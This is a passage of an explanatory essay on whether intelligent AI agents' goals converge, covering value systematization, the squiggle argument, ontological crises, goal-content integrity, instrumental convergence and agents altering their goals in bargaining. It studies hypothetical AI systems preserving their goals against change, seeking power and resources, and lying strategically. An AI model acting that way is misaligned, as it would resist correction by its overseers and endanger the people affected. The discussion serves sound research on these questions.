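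The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this process value systematization. His 2023 post of the same name defines it as learning to represent one's old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Scientists do something similar with beliefs. Newton's mechanics turned out to be a special case of general relativity, and the theory of evolution explained many separate facts about animals. But a scientist who simplifies a theory still has to match the data. Ngo thinks an agent that simplifies its values faces a similar constraint, which he calls conservatism: preserving the values and goals it already has. Utilitarians care much more about simplicity than about conservatism, so they accept conclusions that strike most people as wrong.

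His evidence comes from human morality. One psychological theory identifies five foundations of morality, including avoiding harm. Ngo says that many Westerners now treat the other four as means to avoiding harm. These people are much less likely than others to condemn an act that breaks a taboo but hurts nobody, such as eating a dead person who had agreed to it. People have little urge to systematize outside morality and rarely try to derive their tastes in food from a principle, for example. Ngo warns that AI systems may systematize their values much less than humans do. One reader added that, according to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, the habit of judging everything by harm is strongest among educated Westerners and weaker among working-class ones. If so, people may pick up the habit from their schooling, and it would be poor evidence about how intelligence affects values.

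Ngo lists several ways the process might go in an AI. A system that valued emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might merge the two into a desire for influence over people. One that valued curiosity, new tools and stockpiles of resources might come to want power. He also gives harmless cases, such as a system that valued human morality and cooperation with other AIs and came to value benevolence towards other agents. In each case the new value is broader than the old ones, but it depends on the values the system started with.

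Simplification can also narrow a goal. Suppose an AI has learned to value acquiring resources, and its developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money would now earn as much reward as valuing resources in general, and if the narrower goal is simpler to represent, the broader one may disappear. Ngo calls this value concretization. So even a strong tendency towards simpler goals wouldn't always produce broad ones.

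### Why trade three values for one?

A reader of Ngo's post asked why an agent would simplify its own goals in this way. If it wants X, Y and Z, and discovers that a single value W would generate all three, it has learned a useful shortcut. It might plan in terms of W when in a hurry, but it would keep checking on X, Y and Z, because those are what it wants. The reader later gave the example of someone who wants one gear in a huge machine to turn once a minute. Learning what the machine is for and what the gear contributes would give her no reason to want a different speed.

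Ngo replied that most values are too vague to preserve in this way. Many people who live by moral rules think it right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to push a man in front of it. They also think that using a lever rather than one's hands makes no moral difference. Until they do some moral philosophy, their rules don't settle what to do in such cases, or even what counts as lying. An agent that keeps its old values unchanged also keeps gaps like these. Ngo expects highly capable minds to notice that parts of their thinking make no sense, and to correct them. He added that even the gear might not be safe, because its owner's idea of what counts as the same gear could change.

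This is a good reason for an agent to clarify its values, but clearer values needn't be simpler. Another reader pointed out that a person can resolve a conflict between two rules by adding an exception, and that chess experts seem to learn this way, with their rules becoming finer and gaining exceptions as they improve. The trolley problem can also be resolved this way, by forbidding pushing a person but allowing pulling a lever. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. That would fill the gaps in their goals, but a utility function can be extremely long.

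Filling them also takes effort. Bostrom observes that an agent which never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having inconsistent beliefs and avoids the effort of fixing them. The same goes for values that conflict only in situations the agent never expects to face. A superintelligence that tried out strange plans would presumably run into many more conflicts than we do, as Ngo argues in his later work. An agent that pursues its goals hard will look for cases that don't fit its categories, and if it classifies each one arbitrarily, its concepts will become more and more complicated. This is his best argument that clarity and simplicity go together. It is still an argument about effort, so its force depends on how much complexity the agent can handle.

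### From broad values to tiny patterns

In 2024 Ngo gave a deliberately simplified argument that this process might end in an extreme. He was trying to make sense of Yudkowsky's scenario in which a superintelligence fills the universe with some microscopic pattern that means nothing to us. Yudkowsky calls such patterns "squiggles", and his scenario is a version of the familiar paperclip scenario.

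Ngo's argument begins with the idea that intelligence requires compression. A mind that finds a pattern in its observations can store the pattern and forget most of the details, as an astronomer can replace a table of planetary positions with a few equations. More intelligent minds find more patterns, so their representations get shorter. An agent has to represent its goals as well as its beliefs, so its representations of its goals should get shorter too. Ngo then argues that the simplest goals have a broad scope and add up over small parts. If both claims are true, and nothing stops the process, increasingly intelligent agents will tend towards filling the universe with squiggles.

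A goal adds up, or is *decomposable*, if an agent can score the parts of an outcome separately and then sum the scores:

$$U(\text{outcome}) = u(\text{part}_1) + u(\text{part}_2) + \dots + u(\text{part}_n)$$

Such a goal is simpler because the agent needs only a rule for scoring one part and can ignore how the parts affect each other. Ngo distinguishes four kinds of decomposability. The first is over time. Someone who wants to hear as many hours of birdsong as possible can score each hour separately, whereas wanting one's life to end better than it began requires comparing different times. Decomposability over space works the same way. An agent can count squiggles one cubic millimetre at a time, but it can't measure justice like that. The smaller the parts, the less the agent has to specify, which is why the argument leads to patterns the size of molecules.

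A goal can also be decomposable over possible worlds. An agent that maximizes expected utility can score each possible result of a gamble separately, whereas someone who dislikes risk for its own sake also cares how widely the results are spread. A goal can also be decomposable over features. A buyer might score a house separately on light, size and location and add the scores. She can't value a pair of shoes this way, because the left shoe is nearly worthless without the right one.

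A goal's scope affects how simple it is, because any limit has to be specified. An agent that wants as many squiggles as possible in a particular room needs to know whether the doorway counts and what happens to the goal if somebody knocks down a wall. A limit that comes from physics, such as the region that light from here could ever reach, leaves fewer such details to specify.

One reader objected that an AI is a function from digital inputs to digital outputs, and that no goal about the arrangement of the universe looks simple in those terms. The shortest goals might concern the inputs themselves, as AIXI's does. Even if the objection is wrong, the argument predicts only that goals will be squiggle-like, not that two superintelligences would choose the same squiggle. If they chose different ones, they would have to fight over the same atoms.

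### Ngo's second thoughts

Ngo corrected the argument in a follow-up post, pointing out that compressed knowledge is slow to use. A chemist could in theory deduce all of chemistry from the Standard Model, physicists' theory of elementary particles, but doing so would take too long to be practical. Humans and language models therefore memorize a huge number of facts that they could in principle work out, and a superintelligence would still save time by doing the same.

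He gives the example of a park ranger who knows thousands of facts about the local animals and then learns the theory of evolution. She could forget some of the facts and derive them again when she needed them, but remembering them is much handier, so the theory adds to what she stores. She also gains new categories, such as costly signalling (behaviour that shows an animal's quality because a weaker animal couldn't manage it), and she can make better guesses about a species that moves into the park.

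Ngo therefore replaces compression with what he calls *systematicity*, the extent to which a mind stores its representations in a hierarchy, with simple ones at the top from which it could derive the rest. He admits that he can't rigorously show that intelligence increases systematicity. He argues by analogy with organizations, comparing a systematic mind to a company with few competing power blocs rather than one with few employees.

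This considerably weakens the argument for squiggles. A mind can be highly systematic and still contain an enormous number of concepts, at every scale from molecules to civilizations. Ngo had already applied this point to goals in *Value systematization*. If simplicity is measured in the agent's own ontology, a superintelligence with a concept for everything may find "maximize intelligence" or "maximize power" about as simple as a molecular pattern, and "maximize human flourishing" might be nearly as simple. Those goals would also be much closer to its earlier ones.

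Another objection is that systematicity might apply to beliefs but not to goals, since only beliefs have to match reality. Ngo answers, much as Taylor does in defending the obliqueness thesis, that beliefs and goals are hard to tell apart. In people, having a goal often seems roughly the same as being deeply convinced that achieving it would be good. But evidence can correct a belief without changing what an agent cares about, as with Taylor's two farmers.

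### A shorter description of the same goal

One of Ngo's critics thought the whole argument confused two kinds of simplicity. The critic imagined a dim AI that can choose a number from 1 to 10 and whose goal is to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. When the AI becomes more intelligent and learns the concept of an even number, it can describe its goal as "choose an even number". This description may take fewer than the ten bits needed to store a yes or no for each number, but the AI still accepts the same numbers. The critic concluded that intelligence shortens the description of nearly every goal without making an agent more likely to adopt any particular one.

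This is correct as long as the choice is between the numbers from 1 to 10. If somebody adds 11 and 12, the AI has to extend its goal, and the result depends on how it described the goal. "Choose an even number" permits 12, but the original list doesn't. "Choose twice a whole number from 1 to 5" is also fairly short, but it picks out the same numbers as the list and so excludes 12. Simplicity can thus affect what an agent wants in situations its old goal didn't cover, and a superintelligence would probably meet a lot of these. But several short descriptions may fit the old cases equally well, so two agents that start with the same goal could extend it differently.

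Another reader asked why intelligence shouldn't make goals more complicated. A dog's goals seem more complex than a paramecium's, and a human's more complex than a dog's. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't understand. An intelligent animal may represent a given thing more compactly than a stupid one, but it also represents many things that the stupid one can't, and it may have goals about some of them. The first critic similarly described growing up as appreciating more of the intricacy of life with every increase in wisdom. These comparisons are suggestive, though dogs and humans differ in their evolutionary history as well as their intelligence. They do show that being able to compress a goal doesn't stop an agent from acquiring more goals.

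Ngo's reply gives the best example in the debate of how better knowledge might simplify what someone wants. Suppose a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat wants to reach its edge, and then learns that it is round. To keep her original goal, she would need a very long description of a world where the laws of physics are wrong and every photograph from space is a fake, and of where the edge is in that world. It would be more natural for her to adapt the goal to something her new ontology can easily express, such as going into space, reaching one of the poles or, more loosely, pushing back the frontiers of exploration. Ngo thinks that many old goals would each turn into one of a few simple new ones.

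The traveller's goal itself changes here, not only its description. But at least three simple goals could replace it, and travellers who had all wanted to see the edge could end up in Antarctica, in orbit and in a laboratory. Her case is also unusual because her goal depended on a false belief. She may have wanted to see the edge only to become famous, in which case seeing it was never a final goal, and learning about the globe changed only her plans.

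Ngo says the argument applies less strongly to goals that a new ontology makes untidy but not meaningless. People once thought of air as a basic substance. We now know it is a mixture, about 78% nitrogen and 21% oxygen, so someone with a goal about air must decide how far the proportions can vary before it is no longer air. Caring about gas in general might be simpler, but it would not suit someone who wants air to breathe, because some gases, such as chlorine, are poisonous. An agent has a reason to keep a complicated concept when the details matter to what it wants.

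### Translating a goal

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc looks for a systematic way to carry a goal from one ontology to another. He imagines an agent that understands only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor sharply defined, its goal may no longer refer to anything. An agent like AIXI avoids this problem because its goal concerns only its own inputs, which stay the same however it explains them. De Blanc finds that unsatisfactory, since people who build machines usually want them to change something in the outside world.

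His method finds a map from the new ontology to the old one. For each state $s$ of the world as the agent now understands it, the map $\phi$ gives the probability that $s$ corresponds to each old state $o$. The agent can then value the new state by averaging over the old ones:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{o} \phi(o \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(o)$$

De Blanc chooses the map by requiring that each ontology can substitute for the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old ontology, predicts what an action would do, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as if it had stayed in the new ontology. The same should hold in the other direction, and the agent should expect the same sensations under both ontologies. A program searches for the pair of maps, one in each direction, that minimizes the total mismatch.

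De Blanc tested this on a robot in a corridor. The robot can step left or right and can detect whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It starts with a model in which the corridor has four squares, then discovers that there are five. After ten runs from random starting points, the best map matched each end with the same end, and the second and fourth squares with the old second and third. The new middle square corresponded to each of the old middle squares with a probability of about one half. The right-hand square therefore kept its utility of 1 and all the others had 0, so the robot's goal was still to stand at the right end.

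Suppose the robot had instead valued the four squares at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The same map would give the five squares values of 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. The translated goal is slightly more complicated than the original because it covers five squares instead of four. The method compares how well the two ontologies predict, and the length of the goal plays no part in it, so it has no tendency to simplify the goal.

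The method shows that an agent can sometimes change its ontology and keep its goal, as Ngo's first critic expected. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and acknowledges that it works only for models with a finite number of states and is too slow for large ontologies. It also relies on the old and new ontologies having a similar structure, as two corridors do when one has an extra square. A flat Earth and a globe are less alike, because nothing on a globe behaves as the edge of a flat Earth was supposed to.

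Translation can also leave an agent with an awkward goal. One critic of the method imagined a robot that wants to go as far as possible along a line of ten positions, and then finds that each position is really ten smaller ones. If the map assigns every small position to the large one that contains it, the robot will value the last ten equally and stop at the first of them. We would expect it to want to go all the way, but it would need a further preference about utility functions to do so, such as a preference for smooth ones or ones that a short program can compute. Simplicity could then shape the new goal, but only because the robot's designer had included that preference.

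Better physics could even make agents' goals diverge. Two agents might believe in Newton's single universal time and share the goal of making happy lives last as long as possible. They might then learn from Einstein that a person travelling at about 87% of the speed of light lives through one hour while a stationary clock counts two. The first agent might decide to measure lives by stationary clocks and send happy people off at that speed, so that eighty happy years count as 160. The second might use people's own watches, by which the journey adds nothing, and keep them at home to save fuel.

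### How much depends on simplicity

In a comment on Ngo's argument, Yudkowsky wrote that his own argument doesn't depend on simplicity. The claim that matters to him is that a misaligned superintelligence would make things of no value, even from a very broad-minded point of view, though these could be large and intricate, like giant mechanical clocks.

He does think small things are more likely than large ones, for a reason that has little to do with how minds represent their goals. If every clock scores one point, an agent with a tonne of metal can make a thousand clocks that weigh a kilogram each or a million that weigh a gram each, so it will make the smallest clocks that still count as clocks. An agent with a long and complicated definition of a clock would do the same.

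Ngo asked how likely it was that a misaligned superintelligence would mainly value tiny squiggles. Yudkowsky had never considered the question before and guessed odds of about 1 to 3, or one chance in four. He added that this didn't sound wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. If the odds could be off by two orders of magnitude, the probability could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 97%, so the estimate is very imprecise.

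He also said he wouldn't be shocked if AI goals turned out far more complicated than human ones. Gradient descent might produce preferences much faster than natural selection and human learning do, and a significant fraction of them might survive the AI's later reflection, though he thinks the second step is much less likely than the first. Or the AI's first attempts at reflection might contain a lot of odd, detailed noise that becomes permanent. So even the best-known advocate of the squiggle scenario doesn't think reflection has to make goals simple.

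### What an agent loses by changing its goal

Ngo himself raises the strongest consideration against drift. An agent that changes its final goal will stop working for the old one, which gives it a reason to refuse the change, the same reason Häggström's paperclip maker had when it considered protecting ecosystems. Bostrom calls this incentive goal-content integrity. Squiggles would be worthless to nearly any agent that didn't already want them, so an agent that could see its reflections leading there would stop. Ngo thinks it might even accept being less intelligent to keep its goals. Human developers would presumably also be trying to prevent the drift.

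An agent has an incentive to preserve its goals only if it judges the future by the goals it has now. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of agent. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips expects to make a thousand of them, but can press a button that replaces its goal with "do nothing". A *hedonistic* agent evaluates the future with whatever utility function it will have by then, so it presses the button because its new goal will be perfectly satisfied. A *realistic* agent uses its current utility function and foresees that its later self will act on the new one. It expects no paperclips if it presses the button, so it doesn't. An *ignorant* agent also uses its current utility function, but fails to see that changing its goal will change how it behaves later, so it may press the button by accident. The paper concludes that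 the ability to self-modify is harmless only in realistic agents.

Hedonistic agents might well end up with very short goals, but they would choose them because they were easy to satisfy. Greater intelligence would help such an agent find such a goal sooner. It would help a realistic agent recognize and avoid changes it would regret, including slow ones. Suppose each round of reflection independently altered 1% of an agent's choices. After a hundred rounds, only about 37% of its original choices would be intact (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The agent might approve every step if it compared each version only with the previous one. Looking ahead would let it compare the last version with the first.

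But goal-content integrity protects only what an agent's goals already determine. The traveller who wanted to see the edge of the world can't preserve her goal by refusing to think, and the AI that chose even numbers has to do something about 12. Where an agent's existing goals don't settle what to do, it can extend them in a simple way without going against them.

### When part of a goal is not worth its memory

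Bostrom lists a few situations in which an agent would change its final goals on purpose. It might do so to win the trust of others in a bargain, for example, or because one of its goals was to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. In the case relevant to simplicity, an agent has an instrumental reason to delete part of its utility function if storing or processing that part takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever make a difference.

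Suppose one clause in an agent's utility function covers a very rare situation. If the situation arises, having the clause will make the outcome better by 1,000 units of utility, but the chance of this is one in a billion. The clause is then worth

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.000001 \text{ units}$$

If the memory needed to store the clause could do 0.00001 units of good elsewhere, ten times what the clause is worth, the agent should drop the clause. It would be making that judgment by its existing goal, including the clause, and not out of a preference for simplicity.

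An agent could simplify its goals this way, but only to a limited extent. It deletes a clause only if it expects to lose less than it saves, so by its old standards the new goal is at least as good to have. To become a squiggle maximizer this way, an agent would have to delete nearly everything it cared about, including the parts that mattered every day. An efficient agent would also try less drastic measures first. Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) predicts that autonomous systems will work quickly to improve their efficiency, because they make an improvement once and benefit from it for the rest of their existence. Finding a shorter way to write the same goal, as the AI did with its even numbers, is one such improvement, and it doesn't change what the agent wants.

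More capable machines will probably have cheaper memory, which should weaken the pressure to simplify goals. If the cost of storing the clause falls by a factor of 100, to 0.0000001 units, the clause is worth ten times what it costs and the agent keeps it. A goal a billion bits long would take up 125 megabytes, which a phone can easily store. Ngo expects early artificial general intelligences to be more conservative than people for a similar reason. Human brains have much tighter limits on size and data than artificial neural networks do, so a machine has less need to simplify to match our abilities.

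A reflective agent might still have reason to simplify its goals. Self-Aware Systems expects advanced systems to make every bit of storage count towards expected utility. On this view, each stored clause takes up space the agent could use for something else, and a superintelligence might have excellent uses for spare memory. Bostrom's exception also covers processing. An agent that had to check a million rare clauses before every decision would be very slow, even if it had plenty of room to store them. It could reduce the delay by archiving the clauses and consulting them only when something unusual happened, but it would then need a reliable way to recognise unusual situations.

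An agent operating at greater scale has more reason to keep the clause. Suppose it runs a million copies of itself, and each has its own one-in-a-billion chance of meeting the rare situation. The clause is now worth a million times as much, or 1 unit. If all the copies can consult a single stored version, the burden of storing it is still only 0.00001 units. A more powerful agent also tends to have more at stake in each decision and to get into stranger situations. And a deleted clause is harder to recover than a forgotten fact, because an agent that no longer cares about something has no reason to look it up again. On balance, the need to save storage seems more likely to simplify the goals of small, limited machines than those of a superintelligence.

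If agents do delete clauses from their goals, they needn't delete the same ones. Imagine two machines start with identical goals, including a clause about protecting whales that is worth 1,000 units whenever it matters. One runs a copper mine in a desert, where the clause has a one in a billion chance of mattering, and it drops the clause. The other runs a fishing fleet, where the chance is one in a hundred. There the clause is worth 10 units on average, so the second machine keeps it.

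## Whether competition and bargaining would make goals alike

An agent may have to compete with other agents for the same materials, or may need them to trust its promises. These pressures, which reflection alone would not produce, could make agents act alike, and in some conditions might make them want the same things.

### Different ends, the same means

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis says that some means are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples include survival, better technology and resources. He doesn't want to call these "drives", because an agent can pursue them without feeling an urge to. Most people feel no urge to fill in their tax returns, for example, but they do it because not doing it would get in the way of most other things they want.

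Suppose two machines are on separate islands with plenty of raw materials, and each has one factory and ten years. One machine's goal is to make paperclips, and the other's is to calculate decimal places of pi. In a year, a factory can either produce a million units (paperclips or decimal places) or build a copy of itself. A machine that starts production at once ends up with ten million units. If it spends nine years copying factories, it will have 2⁹ = 512 of them and can produce 512 million units in the tenth year. No plan does better, so both machines might well spend nine years doing exactly the same thing. A visitor in the fifth year would see only factories building factories and couldn't tell which machine had which goal. The goals would be no more alike than before, and if the machines shared an island, their similar plans would make them compete for the same steel.

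The argument depends on machines having goals that more factories would always help them achieve. A machine whose goal was to make one paperclip by this evening would stop once it had made it.

### Drawing goals at random

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Gallow tests the instrumental convergence thesis on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. Every way the world could turn out gets a random score for how much Sia desires it, and Sia does whatever has the highest expected score. If some kind of act comes out best more often than chance would predict, agents with unknown goals will tend to choose it.

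He finds three such tendencies. Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain outcome gets that outcome's score, which may be very high or very low, while an act with four possible outcomes gets an average of their scores, which is rarely extreme enough to be the highest. She also tends to keep her desires, because a future Sia with the same desires will choose what the present one prefers. And she leans towards acts that give her more choices later. If she can take one of ten prizes and sees a different one each day, she will take the first only if she likes it better than the other nine, so the probability that she waits is 9 in 10.

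But Gallow finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources or technology. In one example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a 1 in 6 chance of death, and face the same choice again if she survives. Playing opens up more later choices, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he won't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

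That second point is sound, but Sia is an odd test case. Her score for each outcome is independent of the others, so even if she loves a world with a million paperclips, we can't infer how she feels about a world with a million and one. Few of the goals people worry about are like that. Someone who wants paperclips wants more of them, which is why the machine on the island needs factories.

A reader raised a different objection. Gallow proves that for any two complete plans, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, but the reader pointed out that nearly all the best plans could still begin with improving technology. If 90 out of 100 plans begin that way and all 100 are equally likely to be best, there is a 90% chance that the best plan begins that way. In the same exchange, Gallow accepted that there may be more plans of this kind, but said that they also leave more to chance and that he had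 no idea which effect would be larger.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also assumes random goals, but examines power, which it defines as the range of results an agent can bring about. An agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose one situation over another if it offers all the same options and some extra ones. If the extra options extend the range of results in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose that situation.

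Real choices are seldom so neat, since taking one option usually rules out another. The paper proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. A restaurant that serves each diner one of four dishes at random illustrates the idea behind the proof. A diner may either cross one dish off, which leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/3, or make one dish three times as likely as each of the others, which gives it a probability of 1/2. Ann hates liver and likes the other three dishes equally. Crossing off the liver guarantees her a dish she likes, whereas making another dish more likely gives her only a 5/6 chance of one. Ben likes only the trout. He has a 1/3 chance of getting it if he crosses off another dish and a 1/2 chance if he makes the trout more likely. Neither option is simply more powerful, because the first is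 better for avoiding one bad outcome and the second for getting one good one.

The prediction that agents will seek power is firmer when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any result is attractive whatever the agent wants. The same theory predicts much less in a world with many strong agents, where seeking power is risky and may deprive an agent of a quiet life. The agents' final goals don't become more alike in either case. If their goals conflict and they won't yield to each other, only one can have absolute power.

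Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions the step from "useful" to "a reason to pursue". On one standard account, an act promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more likely than some alternative would, so we have to specify the alternative. Suppose someone warns you that Brett has a reason to cook and eat people, whatever his goals, but the only alternative they considered was cooking and eating poison. Their claim is true, but it gives you no reason to avoid Brett unless he is likely to face that choice.

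Sharadin thinks arguments about resources go wrong in the same way. Seeking enormous amounts of resources helps with almost any goal more than seeking none, but agents will rarely have only those two options. Seeking enormous amounts rather than moderate ones would be dangerous, but many goals give no reason to do it. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to get it with a dollar as with a million.

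The obvious reply is that an agent calculating pi, unlike one buying gum, can always use another computer. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended in this way, and that seeking enormous resources is harder than seeking moderate ones and can fail more disastrously. Both points count against claims about almost every possible goal, but they are less reassuring about the machines companies will actually build. Some of those may well have open-ended goals, and a very capable machine would fail less often.

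### Would selection favour a love of intelligence?

Instrumental convergence leaves final goals unchanged. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, explains and defends a more radical view held by the philosopher Nick Land. He thinks that under selection, agents come to want survival, resources and greater ability for their own sake, not merely as tools for arbitrary ends, and that above all they come to want more intelligence. Agents would then lie close to a diagonal line on Bostrom's graph of intelligence and goals, leading towards one goal, rather than being scattered across the graph. This is the idea behind the diagonality thesis.

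The post accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, and that a superintelligence may know what humans value and not care. But it denies that competition between self-improving machines would lead to such a maximizer. One reason it gives is that the maximizer would have to translate "paperclip" into a new ontology whenever its understanding of physics improved. A rival that simply wants greater ability supposedly avoids this work and should pull ahead. But "greater ability" also needs translating. A machine that wants to be more intelligent has to decide whether a faster copy of itself counts, or a copy that is better at physics and worse at chess, and those questions seem harder than recognising a paperclip.

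The post's other evidence comes from human history. Natural selection gave our ancestors an urge to explore the next valley and to impress each other, and their descendants map the cosmic microwave background and ruin their lives over chess. The post concludes that goals become broader as intelligence grows. That may be right, but the goals in these examples differ widely, and few of the people concerned wanted intelligence above all else. The post also mentions birth control, which is awkward for an argument from selection because people use their intelligence to avoid what selection favours.

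The main reply to Land's view is that an agent can pursue growth as a means. The paperclip maker on the island copied factories as fast as an agent that valued growth for its own sake would have. If it had dangerous rivals, it could postpone making paperclips until it had beaten them. Until then, the two agents would behave the same way, so selection could not favour either. According to the post, a paperclip maker can act this way, but its motives probably would not survive long reflection. However, an agent has an incentive to preserve its final goals, which is a reason to think they might survive.

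Even if wanting paperclips did slow an agent's growth slightly, selection would take time to have much effect. Suppose an agent that values growth expands by 10% a year and a paperclip maker by 9.9%. If they start out equal, the first will be only about 10% larger after a century and about 2.5 times as large after a thousand years. Growth at that rate can't go on much longer, because a kilogram of machinery growing by 10% a year would outweigh all the ordinary matter in the observable universe after about 1,300 years. The paperclip maker would by then be about a third of its rival's size. That might be fatal in a war, but it wouldn't have to be if the two had made peace or were far apart.

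Selection also needs variation and competitors, and a single dominant system could remove both by destroying its rivals and checking every copy of itself for errors. The post calls this possibility the crux and says it would make the post's conclusion much less comforting. It replies that the dominant system would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for threats it can't fully foresee. All of that takes intelligence, but the system needn't value intelligence for its own sake.

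It isn't clear that selection favours intelligence. One reader of the post pointed out that ants are enormously successful, and that software could reproduce far more easily than ants and copy useful tricks from its competitors. Huge numbers of simple, varied programs might then defeat a few brilliant ones. The post's author replied that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. That may be true of ants, but programs that mutate by the minute could adapt much faster.

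### Changing a goal to get a better deal

Agents might also change their own goals to influence each other. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, give an example. A machine that values only paperclips promises to reward Alice if she helps it. Suppose her help would gain it 100 paperclips and the reward would use up 10. Once she has helped, the machine has no reason to give up those 10, so Alice expects it to break its promise and doesn't help. If the machine visibly rewrites its utility function to put a high value on keeping its word, Alice will trust it and help, and it will end up with 90 more paperclips than if she had refused.

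Even if behaving honestly would produce more paperclips, the machine may have to change its goal to get Alice's help. She is responding to the machine's goal, which she can partly observe, and with the old goal it would cheat her as soon as she had helped.

Miller and colleagues present such cases as exceptions to a "strong" orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal in *every* environment. (This isn't the strong form that Yudkowsky defends.) In these cases, a cleverer machine would understand bargaining better and so change its goals differently. Miller and colleagues don't dispute the weaker claim that each combination is possible in some environment. For instance, a machine far more powerful than everyone else has no need to please anyone and can keep its goal.

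At the other extreme, they imagine many machines with the same technology competing for scarce resources, where falling slightly behind means death and nobody can agree to limit the competition. Suppose half of Bill's concern is for not betraying his friends, and 51% of Cindy's is. Cindy is the better ally, so Bill has to reach 52% to attract partners, and Cindy then has to respond. The machines would keep giving up their original goals until almost everything they cared about helped them influence other machines. If one utility function were best at this, all the survivors would have nearly the same one.

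Miller and colleagues call this convergence "merely a possibility", and several of their own examples count against it. Suppose machines meet in pairs to divide resources worth 10, and each is either aggressive or passive. Two passive machines get 5 each. An aggressive machine takes all 10 from a passive one, but two aggressive machines fight and lose 5 each. If a fraction $a$ of the machines are aggressive, their average results are:

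$$\text{aggressive: } 10(1-a) - 5a \qquad \text{passive: } 5(1-a)$$

The two are equal when $a = \tfrac12$. When fewer machines than that are aggressive, the aggressive ones do better, and when more are, the passive ones do. Competition would therefore keep both kinds. Negotiation can work the same way. A machine that would rather get nothing than less than $80 out of $100 will do well against flexible partners, but two such machines will never agree, so both will get nothing.

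Bargaining also doesn't always reward the same virtues. For example, a machine might be defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the fields if it can't tell which it is facing. If the attacker knows that the machine can't lie, the machine will say its castle is strong whenever that is true. The attacker can then infer from silence that the castle is weak, so the machine loses the castle half the time. If the attacker knows that the machine might lie, the machine can't convince it that the castle is strong, so the attacker always raids the fields. If the machine loses 100 points when the castle is destroyed and 20 when the fields are raided, it loses 50 on average when it is known to be honest and 20 when it is known to be a possible liar.

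Some changes would even make goals stranger. A paperclip maker that expects enemies might make itself hate green paperclips, hoping its enemies would produce millions of them out of spite and so advance its original goal of making paperclips.

### Two agents with one goal

Bargaining would produce identical goals most directly through a merger. Suppose a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker each want as much as possible of their own product. Together they have 100 tonnes of steel wire and 100 tonnes of steel sheet. A tonne of wire makes a million paperclips or half a million thumbtacks, and a tonne of sheet makes a million thumbtacks or half a million paperclips. If they fought, the winner would take everything and could make 150 million of its product. The paperclip maker would have a 60% chance of winning, so it expects 0.6 × 150 = 90 million paperclips from a war, while the thumbtack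 maker expects 0.4 × 150 = 60 million thumbtacks.

They could instead both adopt the utility function

$$U = 0.6\,P + 0.4\,T$$

where $P$ is the number of paperclips and $T$ the number of thumbtacks, both in millions. A tonne of wire is now worth 0.6 as paperclips and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 as thumbtacks, so it becomes paperclips. A tonne of sheet is worth 0.4 as thumbtacks and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 as paperclips, so it becomes thumbtacks. The merged agents make 100 million of each, which both original agents prefer to war, even before counting what a war would destroy.

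The weights don't guarantee anyone 40% of the output. If sheet had been just as good for paperclips as for thumbtacks, the merged agents would have made only paperclips, and the thumbtack maker should have refused the deal or demanded a different formula.

After the merger the two agents have exactly the same goal, but it is more complicated than either of the old ones. Suppose it takes 5,000 bits to specify paperclips and 6,000 to specify thumbtacks, with 2,000 of those bits in common because both descriptions need the concept of steel, for example. The weights and the instruction to add take another 50. The merged goal then takes about

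$$5{,}000 + 6{,}000 - 2{,}000 + 50 = 9{,}050 \text{ bits}$$

A merger can also shorten a goal. If one agent wants red paperclips, another wants paperclips of every other colour, and they give both wishes equal weight, the merged goal is a desire for paperclips. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the merged goal would still have to mention red. A merger shortens the description only when the goals happen to fit together, so most mergers should lengthen it, and a merger of a thousand agents with unrelated goals could lengthen it enormously.

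Careful agents might add safeguards too. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker merge their goals with equal weights, then meet a powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their merged goal, the extra thumbtacks from cooperating outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree, and the former paperclip maker ends up hating paperclips. It could have prevented this by adding a clause to the merged goal that forbade any later change that was worse by the standard of its original goal. That clause would take more bits and might make its partner trust it less.

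Merging gives the same goal only to the agents that merge. A staple maker and a hairpin maker on another continent could make their own bargain and end up with a different goal. Even if all these agents eventually merged, the weight of each agent's goal in the merged goal would depend on how strong that agent was at the time.

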